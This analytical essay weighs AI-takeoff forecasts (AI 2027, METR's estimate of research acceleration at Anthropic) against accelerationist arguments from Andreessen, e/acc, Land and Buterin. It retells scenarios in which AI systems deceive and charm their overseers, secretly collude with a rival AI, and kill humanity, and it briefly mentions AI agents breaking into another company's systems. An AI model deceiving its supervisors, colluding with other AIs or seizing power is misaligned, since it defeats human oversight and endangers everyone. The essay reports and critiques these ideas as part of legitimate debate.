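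The story then splits. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps going. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, a superintelligence that charms the officials meant to supervise it. It strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and the two present the deal to their governments as a peace treaty. Robots build factories across the world, and for a while people are richer than ever. In 2030 the AI decides humans are in the way and kills them with biological weapons.

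In the "slowdown" ending, the committee brings in outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. These also become superintelligent, in 2028, but they do what the committee wants. The world becomes peaceful and very wealthy, and a handful of people on the committee hold more power than anyone in history. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not endorse this course either, and they think it is optimistic to have OpenBrain solve alignment so easily. They now want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

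### How research could speed itself up

The AI 2027 scenario depends on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the term only for AI that develops its own successor without human help, which the company had not achieved and did not consider inevitable. But AI can speed up research long before it can do that research without people.

If superintelligence is ten years of human research away, it would take five years with AI that doubles the speed of research and one year with AI that makes research ten times as fast. A mixture is more realistic, since AI gets better as the research goes on. If AI doubles the speed for the first half of the work and multiplies it by ten for the second, the first half takes two and a half years and the second takes six months, for a total of three years.

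Now suppose that researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to finish, and that AI can't shorten the wait because the company has only so many chips.

| How much AI speeds up the researchers' own work | Time needed if nothing else holds them up | Time needed if half the original time is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 times | 5 years | 7.5 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 5.5 years |
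| 2 times, then 10 times | 3 years | 6.5 years |

With this bottleneck, even an infinitely fast researcher would need five years. Any task that AI cannot speed up limits progress in the same way. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Kwa, a researcher at METR, reasoned that if half of an engineer's work is something other than code, and that half is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double research output. Some of the extra code is therefore probably work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

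Real bottlenecks usually limit progress less than the one in the table, because a researcher with more time to think can choose better experiments or run smaller ones. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, tried to allow for this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by assuming that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Under the formula she uses, researchers must work four times as fast to find improvements twice as fast, and a hundred times as fast to find them ten times as fast.

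Besides better algorithms, progress also comes from training on more chips, which AI research does not directly speed up. If the two sources contributed equally at first, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, and researchers would have to work nine times as fast. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Cotra roughly estimates that a company that had sustained doubled progress for several months would need AI to be speeding up its researchers about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own figure at about twelve.

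These numbers support both sides of the argument. They mean that doubling the speed of overall progress is a much bigger achievement than it sounds. But under the same assumptions, making overall progress ten times as fast would require researchers to work about 360 times as fast, even before ideas got harder to find. Kokotajlo and colleagues had something like this in mind when they gave OpenBrain hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4. It is unclear whether real companies could run that many copies, and whether the copies would be good enough at choosing experiments.

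### A normal technology?

The Knight First Amendment Institute published the best-known alternative, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, twelve days after the scenario appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and argue that AI will take decades to spread. Factory owners got little benefit from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it. They expect the later steps to be slow, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, and people to stay in charge throughout.

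They think the outside world also limits how quickly AI can improve. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, discusses the example of self-driving cars. Developers have to test these cars on real roads to find out how they fail, which takes time, and the public may not want to be test subjects. A program that books people's travel has the same problem. If most useful skills are like this, a company cannot reach superintelligence through computation in a data centre alone.

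Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replied with an essay called *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, summarises its case as being that AI progress has no strict speed limit and no reason to stop short of superintelligence. Dickens also quotes Kokotajlo's analogy for living alongside AIs that think a hundred times faster than people, in which someone lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences the five centuries as five years. The first year brings much political turmoil but few new inventions. In the fourth, railways, the telegraph, electric light and aeroplanes all arrive within months.

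The analogy shows how strange rapid progress would feel, but not that it will happen. A commenter called titotal replied to Dickens that someone in 1965 would have been baffled by a future in which people carry immensely powerful computers in their pockets but no one has travelled further than the Moon. Technologies run into practical limits that are very hard to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor could make the same point about a superintelligence whose machine designs can't be built until the necessary mines, factories and permits are in place.

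Their argument is weakest, however, when applied to AI research, on which the forecast in *AI 2027* depends. This research mostly takes place on computers, in companies that are eager to use their own products and need nobody's permission to do so. The laboratory that built a new system can start using it immediately, while a hospital might take ten years to trust it. So AI could be a normal technology for most of the economy and still speed up its own development, at least in the parts of research that need no contact with the outside world. People would then face much more capable systems before they had adapted to the old ones.

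### Direction and speed

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026), a philosopher broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, identifies three beliefs common among people who work on AI safety. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, that automation to lead quickly to superintelligence, and superintelligence to transform the world almost at once. Each belief combines a claim about the direction of change with a claim about its speed and scale. For instance, a person can accept that AI will do more and more of the research without thinking that it will do nearly all of it by 2028.

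Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments count only against the predicted speed and scale of AI's effects. One is that extraordinary predictions need extraordinary evidence, and no one has ever seen a transformation as large and fast as the one predicted. But he concedes that no sceptical argument he knows of is decisive, and that forecasters who expected little progress have done badly. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with proven records of prediction, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. He concludes that societies should take the more extreme view seriously when they make decisions, even if most people doubt it.

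This is sensible, although "directionally correct" is a smaller concession to the catastrophists than it seems. Their argument depends on speed, because changes spread over fifty years would leave time to try again after a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor may not accept the direction either, since they doubt that superintelligence, as catastrophists imagine it, is coherent enough to predict. Still, the distinction helps in interpreting the evidence from 2026, which is much stronger on direction than on scale.

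### The scenario against events

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published the team's first score, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. Later data raised the figure to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

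Their forecasts moved as well. By the end of 2025 they had become more cautious, and Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, he brought the date forward to the middle of 2028.

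By August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead had compared the predictions with events in more detail. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. They had correctly predicted that early 2026 would be about the automation of coding, and were roughly right that Chinese models would be six months behind. They had also expected China's government to merge its AI projects and put enormous resources into computing power by the middle of the year, but there was no sign of this. They had expected better security at the leading laboratory and, in what they call their biggest error, far more public attention to AI in opinion surveys.

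The authors graded their own forecast and chose what to measure. Even so, three-quarters of the predicted pace is a good result for a detailed forecast about AI. AI 2027 has been more accurate about the technology than about how governments and the public would respond to it. This is a reason for some doubt about the later chapters, which depend heavily on decisions by politicians.

### METR's estimate

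METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best outside evidence on self-improvement. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees, studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers, and accepted no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

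On METR's main measure, an index that combines results from many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

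The estimate has several weaknesses. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the index includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, unlike the task of choosing a promising research project.

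An acceleration can come from people finding a better method rather than from AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes one that seems to have begun in 2024, when companies introduced models trained to reason at length. If 2026 were another step of that kind, the pace might soon return to normal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and no other change in the trend. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included, rule this reading out.

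To avoid helping its competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for thinking that AI caused the acceleration. This means outsiders cannot check the most important part of the report. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence allows more than one interpretation. The report is therefore good evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research at one leading company, but weaker evidence for any particular estimate of the speedup. It does not establish whether the effect will grow. The trend has lasted only one year, so there is little data behind Cotra's calculation that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

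Within days, Kokotajlo's group responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. That put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on a measure where it had lagged badly in August. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. All the authors now think AI will probably be able to replace a company's whole research staff in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows it down. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

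So the forecast has returned to about where it started. This does not confirm the original forecast, because the largest single reason for the change was METR's report, which has many uncertainties. The model also needs repair, because it gave such low odds to what its makers now believe has happened, and they say they are not yet sure what is wrong with it. Sceptics can fairly point out that dates that move by two years within twelve months deserve little trust, but every revision published in 2026 moved the dates closer.

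### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than, say, faster growth in computing power. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, and on November 10 it said that it had.

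*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its general rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic states with some uncertainty that this model has not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. Anthropic's announcement is therefore a forecast, not a claim that AI now does its research unaided.

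METR suspects that Anthropic was slow to recognise the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe in mid-July but thinks they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by then. The company and an outside evaluator now more or less agree on the direction, which would have been hard to imagine when *AI 2027* came out. Neither has shown that the remaining steps will take months, as they do in the story.

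### Fast timelines on both sides

Even if AI advanced as fast as *AI 2027* forecasts, that would not settle the argument between catastrophists and accelerationists. In both of the scenario's endings, superintelligence arrives within about a year of automated coding, and whether people survive depends on the AI's goals. When the scenario came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and all three kept building it. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will welcome the same forecast that frightens Kokotajlo, and may take it as a reason to hurry.

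Cotra (2026) observes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that many people who worry little about extinction now expect AGI within ten years or even five. She thinks the disagreement has moved to what happens next. People who are calm about AI tend to expect a long gap between machines that can do scientists' intellectual work and machines that transform the physical world, while catastrophists tend to expect a short one. She makes the dispute concrete by asking how many years' worth of progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would take place each year once AI had automated all the thinking, which is hard to predict from language-model benchmarks.

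The reactions to METR's report only partly fit this picture. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Many others remain sceptical. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought him together with Kokotajlo in late November. Kokotajlo gave better than even odds that AI would improve itself to superintelligence within about three years using roughly the chips that companies already have. Erdil put the odds at 10 to 20 percent, and his median date for the automation of all work was 2040.

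Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two men agreed on. Both thought that even Erdil's odds were high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might one day need a treaty. They also disagreed over how much can be inferred from today's AIs, which are mostly pleasant to deal with, about the way far more powerful ones would treat people, and no timeline could resolve that disagreement.

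## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and effective accelerationism

Accelerationists can expect AI to advance as fast as *AI 2027* forecasts and look forward to it. Their reasons come mainly from *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and the writings of effective accelerationism (e/acc). In the manifesto, Marc Andreessen argues from economics that faster technology improves people's lives and that slowing AI causes deaths. E/acc starts from physics. Its founders announced it in May 2022 and explained the theory that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) wrote under their Twitter names. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

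Andreessen's manifesto and effective accelerationism have different aims. Andreessen wants progress for the sake of people, while Verdon wants it for the sake of intelligence, whether or not it is human. The two are easy to confuse because Andreessen has ties to the movement. 404 Media, in *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, noted that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter name and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. Verdon and bayeslord also come first in his list of "patron saints".

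### Growth, markets and the cost of delay

Andreessen's manifesto consists mostly of short statements beginning "We believe", which together form an argument. It starts with the claim that "everything good is downstream of growth". Andreessen expects stagnation to bring infighting and eventually collapse, because in an economy that isn't growing, one group can gain only by taking from another. "Everything good" is an exaggeration, since people had friendship and music long before economic growth. A more modest version of the claim is hard to dispute, because long lives and low child mortality have mostly come with growth, or with technology that richer countries paid for.

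Andreessen then lists three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are starting to shrink, and resources have limits, so he concludes that only technology can drive growth forever. Economists have long attributed most growth to technology. In 1957 Robert Solow estimated that it accounted for seven-eighths of the rise in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949. But his estimate counted all growth that was not due to extra machinery, so it also included better schooling and management.

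Andreessen follows the economist Friedrich Hayek on who should decide which technology to build. Hayek argued that no planner can gather the necessary knowledge, because it is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. A nurse, for example, knows which part of her shift wastes the most time, but an official in the capital does not. Prices carry some of that knowledge to companies, which try things out and drop whatever nobody buys. Andreessen also cites William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic." But that figure is an average for the whole American economy in the decades after the Second World War. It doesn't show how the other 98 percent is divided, and it leaves out harm to people who never bought the product.

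Andreessen applies these ideas to AI, which he calls a "universal problem solver". He expects it to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He therefore thinks that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that letting people die in this way is "a form of murder".

If advanced AI will cure diseases, then delaying it means that people will die who could have been saved, and catastrophists should admit this. Andreessen's charge of murder is much harder to defend, because murder requires an intention to kill and people who want a pause are trying to prevent deaths. If delaying a cure is murder, then so is releasing a dangerous system too early. The important question is which course would lead to more deaths, and Andreessen does not try to answer it.

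Andreessen's best historical example is nuclear power. He blames the turn away from it on the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should be held back until there is good evidence that it is safe. He thinks the principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, which is doubtful, since legal scholars usually trace it to West German environmental law. But countries that turned away from nuclear power burned more coal instead, and coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity, even counting Chernobyl. Fear of a rare, dramatic accident led governments to accept many more ordinary deaths. Still, the world survived Chernobyl and learned from it, and catastrophists deny that it could do the same after losing control of a superintelligence.

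The manifesto does not answer this. Andreessen lists "existential risk" next to "sustainability" and "tech ethics" as names for a sixty-year campaign of demoralization, and promises that people will always be the masters of technology. A few months earlier, in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had called the fear that AI would decide to kill people a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code and, unlike a living thing, has no goals. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because software can pursue a goal without being alive, as Stockfish does and as the agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 did.

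Andreessen also attacks straw men, for example on medicine. Hardly anyone who wants to limit the largest training runs also wants to stop hospitals from using AI to read scans, and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would not restrict such systems. A pause would still delay any cures that only a much more powerful AI could find, but Andreessen conflates those cures with benefits that don't require such an AI.

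Andreessen says that his philosophy is not political and that he is not a utopian. Meyer (2023) disputes both claims in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Other critics were more disturbed by the tone. Andreessen rewrites a line from the Italian Futurists' 1909 manifesto to praise technology as a "violent assault" on the unknown. He also lists the Futurist manifesto's author, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, among his patron saints. Marinetti later helped write the founding programme of Italian fascism. The Conversation's *A new Silicon Valley manifesto reveals the bleak, dangerous philosophy* notes that Andreessen once described his investing as "funding imperial, will-to-power people". It is reasonable to find this alarming, but it doesn't refute the manifesto's economic arguments.

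*Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* defends the manifesto and argues that the burden of proof is on "the defender of stasis". This seems right for most inventions. New medicines and aircraft are exceptions. Even in market economies, their makers have to show that they are safe before selling them, because a mistake can kill people who had no way to judge the danger. The question is whether AI should be treated as an exception too.

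### The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon and his friends came up with e/acc in conversations on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) is a transcript of a Spaces conversation with Andreessen. Verdon recalled that the group bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and the "hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control others. One of the founders described physics as a way out of "a nihilistic rabbit hole", the thought that nothing matters because the universe will end in cold and darkness. According to The New Atlantis, some readers welcomed the movement when Verdon launched it, and several asked what it was.

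The physics begins with the second law of thermodynamics. Energy never disappears, but it spreads out and becomes less useful as it does. A cup of coffee cools to room temperature, and the heat never flows back into the cup. Entropy measures how far the energy has spread, and free energy is the part that can still do work, such as turning a wheel or moving a muscle. Living things can stay highly organised without violating the second law because they take in free energy as food or sunlight and give off heat, so the total entropy of the organism and its surroundings still rises.

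In the 2010s the physicist Jeremy England suggested that this helps to explain how life began. Suppose sunlight falls on a pool of molecules. Some arrangements of the molecules absorb more energy than others, which lets them change into new shapes. They then release the energy as heat, and without it they are unlikely to change back. Over time the pool could fill up with arrangements that are good at absorbing sunlight. England called this dissipative adaptation. It draws on an equation by Gavin Crooks that compares the probability of a process with that of the same process in reverse:

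P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy the process produces and k is a constant of nature. If ΔS is ten times k, the process is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to run forwards as backwards, which is why nobody sees coffee heat itself up.

Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing free energy and turning it into entropy. Life is matter of this kind, and it spreads because more copies use more energy. Intelligence finds ways to capture energy faster than evolution does, because an animal that can learn does not have to wait thousands of generations for a new source of food. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many minds. Capitalism moves resources to whichever of them are most useful to civilisation, so Verdon and bayeslord regard it as a form of intelligence too.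 They want people to follow the "will of the universe" by helping this process along.

Their more practical argument against regulation is that a government has only a crude model of a system as complicated as an economy, so its interventions will usually go wrong. They support this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Rules slow adaptation, they argue, because they make companies more alike.

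### Does physics favour intelligence?

The argument goes beyond what the physics supports. Crooks's equation compares a process with its own reversal, not one possible future with another. Predicting which future is more likely also requires knowing how easily matter can reach each one. A pile of dry wood would produce a lot of entropy by burning, but it can sit in a shed for fifty years if nothing ignites it. Experiments and simulations have found something like dissipative adaptation in simple systems, but nobody has shown that it explains the origin of life or capitalism.

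Spreading energy quickly doesn't require intelligence either. If the universe simply favoured whatever uses up free energy fastest, it would favour fires over intelligent beings, because a kilogram of firewood that burns in an hour gives off heat roughly three thousand times as fast as a resting person does per kilogram of body weight.

Verdon could reply that a civilisation, unlike a fire, looks for more fuel when its supply runs out, and may one day collect the light of other stars. This is a good reply, but it relies on ordinary natural selection, which favours the ability to survive and spread. Natural selection does not generally favour intelligence, and bacteria have thrived without it for more than three billion years.

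### From what happens to what people should do

Even if the universe did favour intelligence, it would not follow that people should serve it. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that writers on morals often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. A reader commenting on the *Notes* gives the example of a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, on the grounds that the universe wills her body to return its nutrients to the ecosystem.

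The will of the universe is also useless as a guide to policy, since every policy obeys the second law of thermodynamics. Shutting down every data centre produces entropy, and so does building a new one.

A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, says e/acc supporters tend to answer this objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless. The critic finds this oddly defeatist for a movement that thinks of itself as brave. The answer also undermines the movement's purpose, because if nobody can stop the growth of machine intelligence, it doesn't need a movement to help it. If people can slow it down, resisting it isn't pointless, and supporters need another reason not to.

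The argument would be better if it included a belief about what is good, and Verdon seems to hold one. A supporter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong discussion, says Verdon thinks a world with more consciousness is more valuable than one with less. Someone who believes this has a reason to want life to spread through the galaxy, so the argument would only need physics to show that life can spread that far.

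But this version raises the urgent new question of whether the machines that spread through the galaxy would be conscious. If they were not, the universe would be full of activity but have nobody in it to enjoy or value anything. Verdon and bayeslord assume that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold, and say "zombie" machines are no cause for worry because evolution would put them at a disadvantage. They give no evidence for either claim. It is hard to see why lacking consciousness would be a disadvantage, since computers already beat people at many tasks without any clear sign of it.

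### Nick Land

Both texts borrow from Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at Warwick University in the 1990s and helped lead the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there. Land described capitalism as a feedback loop that nobody controls, in which profit pays for better machines, the machines produce more profit, and people become a little less necessary with each cycle. He thought that capitalism was gradually assembling an artificial intelligence and using humanity as its raw material. In the 1994 essay *Meltdown*, he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," and unlike most people who make such predictions, he found the prospect thrilling.

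In 2013 Land also rejected the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. He argued that a system devoted to making itself more intelligent would outcompete one devoted to anything else, such as making paperclips. So he and Yudkowsky both expect machines that have no use for people, but Yudkowsky considers this the worst possible outcome, while Land thinks people object to it only because they are human.

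Andreessen takes little from Land except a phrase. He credits Land with the "techno-capital machine", his name for technology and markets working together, but says this machine "works for us", which Land denied. Verdon and bayeslord are closer to Land. They credit him with the idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence, and they too are willing to see it leave biology behind. But they are much more hopeful, and they ask people to help, whereas the process Land described doesn't depend on anyone's support. Land has still spoken well of e/acc.

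The political resemblance between Land and e/acc is looser. Land's *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) attacks democracy, and he prefers small states that people can leave over large ones where they can vote. In a side note, Verdon and bayeslord express excitement about "network states", new communities with different rules that would compete for members and money. They do not reject democracy outright, as Land does, and many people who put "e/acc" after their names have probably never read him.

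### Tool, partner or successor

Accelerationists have at least three different pictures of the future. In Andreessen's, AI remains a tool that people own and control. It makes goods so plentiful that they become "as cheap as pencils", and each person uses a thousand times as much energy as an American does today. At least fifty billion people live on Earth, and others settle new planets.

In another picture, people merge with machines, as many Extropians of the 1990s hoped to do. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* describes e/acc as a continuation of the Extropians' discussions about biotechnology, space travel and mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer). Such a world would still have people in it, though perhaps without bodies. Their interests would count because they would be the same people who lived before the merger, or would at least remember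 being them.

Verdon envisions machines succeeding humanity. He and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that consciousness must move into other materials to reach the stars. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun orbits the Earth. They add that humans would never have existed if earlier species had feared new branches on the evolutionary tree. This evolutionary comparison is uncomfortable because most of the closest relatives of modern humans, including the Neanderthals, are extinct.

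The supporter on LessWrong thinks it is a smear to say that Verdon is content for AI to kill everyone, since killing conscious beings would reduce the amount of consciousness in the world. The supporter may well be right about what Verdon wants. But if the total amount of consciousness is what matters, a galaxy full of conscious machines would far outweigh the loss of eight billion people, and nothing in the *Notes* protects people who would like to stay as they are.

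It is unclear how many supporters share this picture. In *What is up with e/acc*, another LessWrong discussion, one commenter says, without giving numbers, that most of them just like technology and see an AI ban as they would a ban on penicillin. A reply, also without numbers, says that many, including at least Verdon, are more openly interested in AI as humanity's successor.

Andreessen's claim that delaying AI causes deaths assumes that humans will survive to benefit from it. If machines replaced humanity, his project would have failed completely, while Verdon's might have succeeded. Someone who supports fast development for its medical benefits therefore has a strong reason to care about alignment, and more in common with a cautious safety researcher than with someone who welcomes a successor species.

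### Can markets keep AI safe?

The same LessWrong supporter says the real disagreement is about whether markets make AI behave well without outside help. A company whose AI insults its customers or deletes their files will lose them to a rival, so it has a good commercial reason to work on alignment. Many accelerationists also expect a world with competing AIs to be safer than a world with one, because the others would stop any single system from taking over.

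Markets do push companies in this direction, but only as far as customers can see and punish bad behaviour. They are poor at preventing harm to bystanders, which is why governments regulate pollution. They also improve by trial and error, as bad companies go bankrupt, much as the population in Fisher's theorem improves because its less successful members die out. If a failure killed everyone, no one would be left to choose a better product. Having many AIs does not remove the danger either. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a secret deal at humanity's expense.

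Verdon and bayeslord are more convincing when they criticize central control, which fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt or misinformed, because nobody below them can correct the mistake. This objection applies to the treaty MIRI wants, and pointing out that the market might fail does not answer it. Someone who rejects both unregulated competition and a powerful central authority needs a third approach.

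### Speeding up defence first

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism*, an essay written partly in response to Andreessen. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does more harm than people think. But he considers AI an exception because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses humans, and he has put the chance of disaster at about 10 percent. He also objected that accelerationists pay too little attention to which technologies they speed up.

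Buterin calls his alternative d/acc. The "d" mainly stands for "defensive", though he says it can also stand for "decentralized", "democratic" or "differential". He notes that some technologies make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them. He wants people to develop the protective ones first and fastest, such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software proved by computer to be free of certain errors. He argues that freedom lasts longer where defence is easy, and points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it to stay independent and largely govern itself from below. He says that where attack is easy, people tend to hand power to a strong government in return for protection.

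This improves on e/acc by giving a reason to prefer some kinds of progress to others, and by lowering the risk from AI without requiring everyone to trust one authority. Even people who think extinction is very unlikely would benefit from cleaner air and safer software.

The main difficulty with favouring defensive technologies is that many can also be used for attack. An AI that finds software flaws helps companies fix them and criminals exploit them, and who gains more depends on who acts first. Markets also underfund many defences. If an airline installs excellent air filters, people who never fly with it are also less likely to catch something, but they don't pay for the filters. An accelerationist could add that someone must decide what counts as defensive, which brings back the planner Hayek warned about. Buterin's answer is to rely mostly on grants, open-source projects and scattered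 donors.

The catastrophists' objection is more serious. Good filters and secure software might stop a criminal who uses AI, but MIRI would not expect them to stop a superintelligence, which could find weaknesses no human defender had thought of. Buterin has partly accepted this. In January 2025 he suggested that if milder measures such as legal liability were not enough, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two to gain time. AI chips would need weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. This is close to MIRI's "off switch", although Buterin would use it only in an emergency.

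### Speed for whose benefit?

Other critics are more concerned with who controls AI than with extinction. In *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, an editorial in *Science*, Okolo (2025) describes accelerationism as the belief that people should develop AI without restraint to transform society. She objects that it serves private interests and proposes "public interest AI", which would be fairer, more sustainable and accountable to voters. Andreessen would answer that private interest serves the public very well if, by Nordhaus's figure, 98 percent of the benefit goes to the public. But Okolo's complaint is partly about who makes the decisions, and people can gain from a technology and still want a say in how others use it.

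An editorial has room for little more than an outline, and this one leaves open who would decide what the public interest is. Accelerationists doubt that a government could know. In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a report for the British think tank IPPR, Jung (2026) takes a similar position but accepts that AI will be utterly transformative, which makes it harder for accelerationists to dismiss him as not understanding the technology. Jung thinks the way companies currently develop AI is "fundamentally misaligned with the public interest", so going faster would mostly produce more of the wrong things.

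Nelson (2025), in *Ten times faster is not 10 times better*, warns that speed alone would make old weaknesses in the scientific research system worse. She was responding to a plan by two American senators to make science ten times as fast by 2030. Her argument applies to any accelerationist who, as the Cosmos Institute complains, treats progress as an end in itself. It applies less to Andreessen's medical examples, because someone who is ill now has an obvious interest in speed.

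### State laws and the race with China

In American politics, accelerationists have focused on stopping states from regulating AI. They argue that a start-up cannot keep track of fifty sets of rules, and they want one light federal law instead. After the Senate rejected one such attempt in July 2025, President Trump tried to achieve part of the same goal by executive order. *The mirage of AI deregulation* (2026), another editorial in Science, argues that this "One Rule" order and related policies are not really deregulation. The administration also directs AI by investing in private companies, controlling immigration and choosing what research to fund. This government direction gets less public scrutiny than ordinary rules would, and it should trouble a follower of Hayek too.

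An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so the accelerationists still need Congress. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November elections, which went heavily to the Democrats. She thinks a federal standard is still possible, but with tougher oversight. The single law that accelerationists asked for could therefore be stricter than they wanted.

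Their other main argument is that America must beat China. Andreessen writes that technologically weak democracies lose to their autocratic rivals, and the Trump administration called its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". AEI, a free-market think tank, praised the plan as "proactionary rather than precautionary". But some people who are usually suspicious of regulation doubt that there is a race. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Race Isn't Real* describes the idea of a race as central to the administration's case for deregulation, and disputes that there is one.

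There are good reasons to worry about China's government having the most powerful AI, but the argument for racing assumes that the winner will control what it builds, which catastrophists deny. It also assumes that China would not slow down if America did, which nobody can know without trying to negotiate. And it is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's economics. If central planning is "doomed to fail", as he says, a country that leaves AI to the market should be able to adopt a few safety rules and still stay ahead. He could reply that China's AI companies also compete in a market, but then the contest is no longer between freedom and planning.

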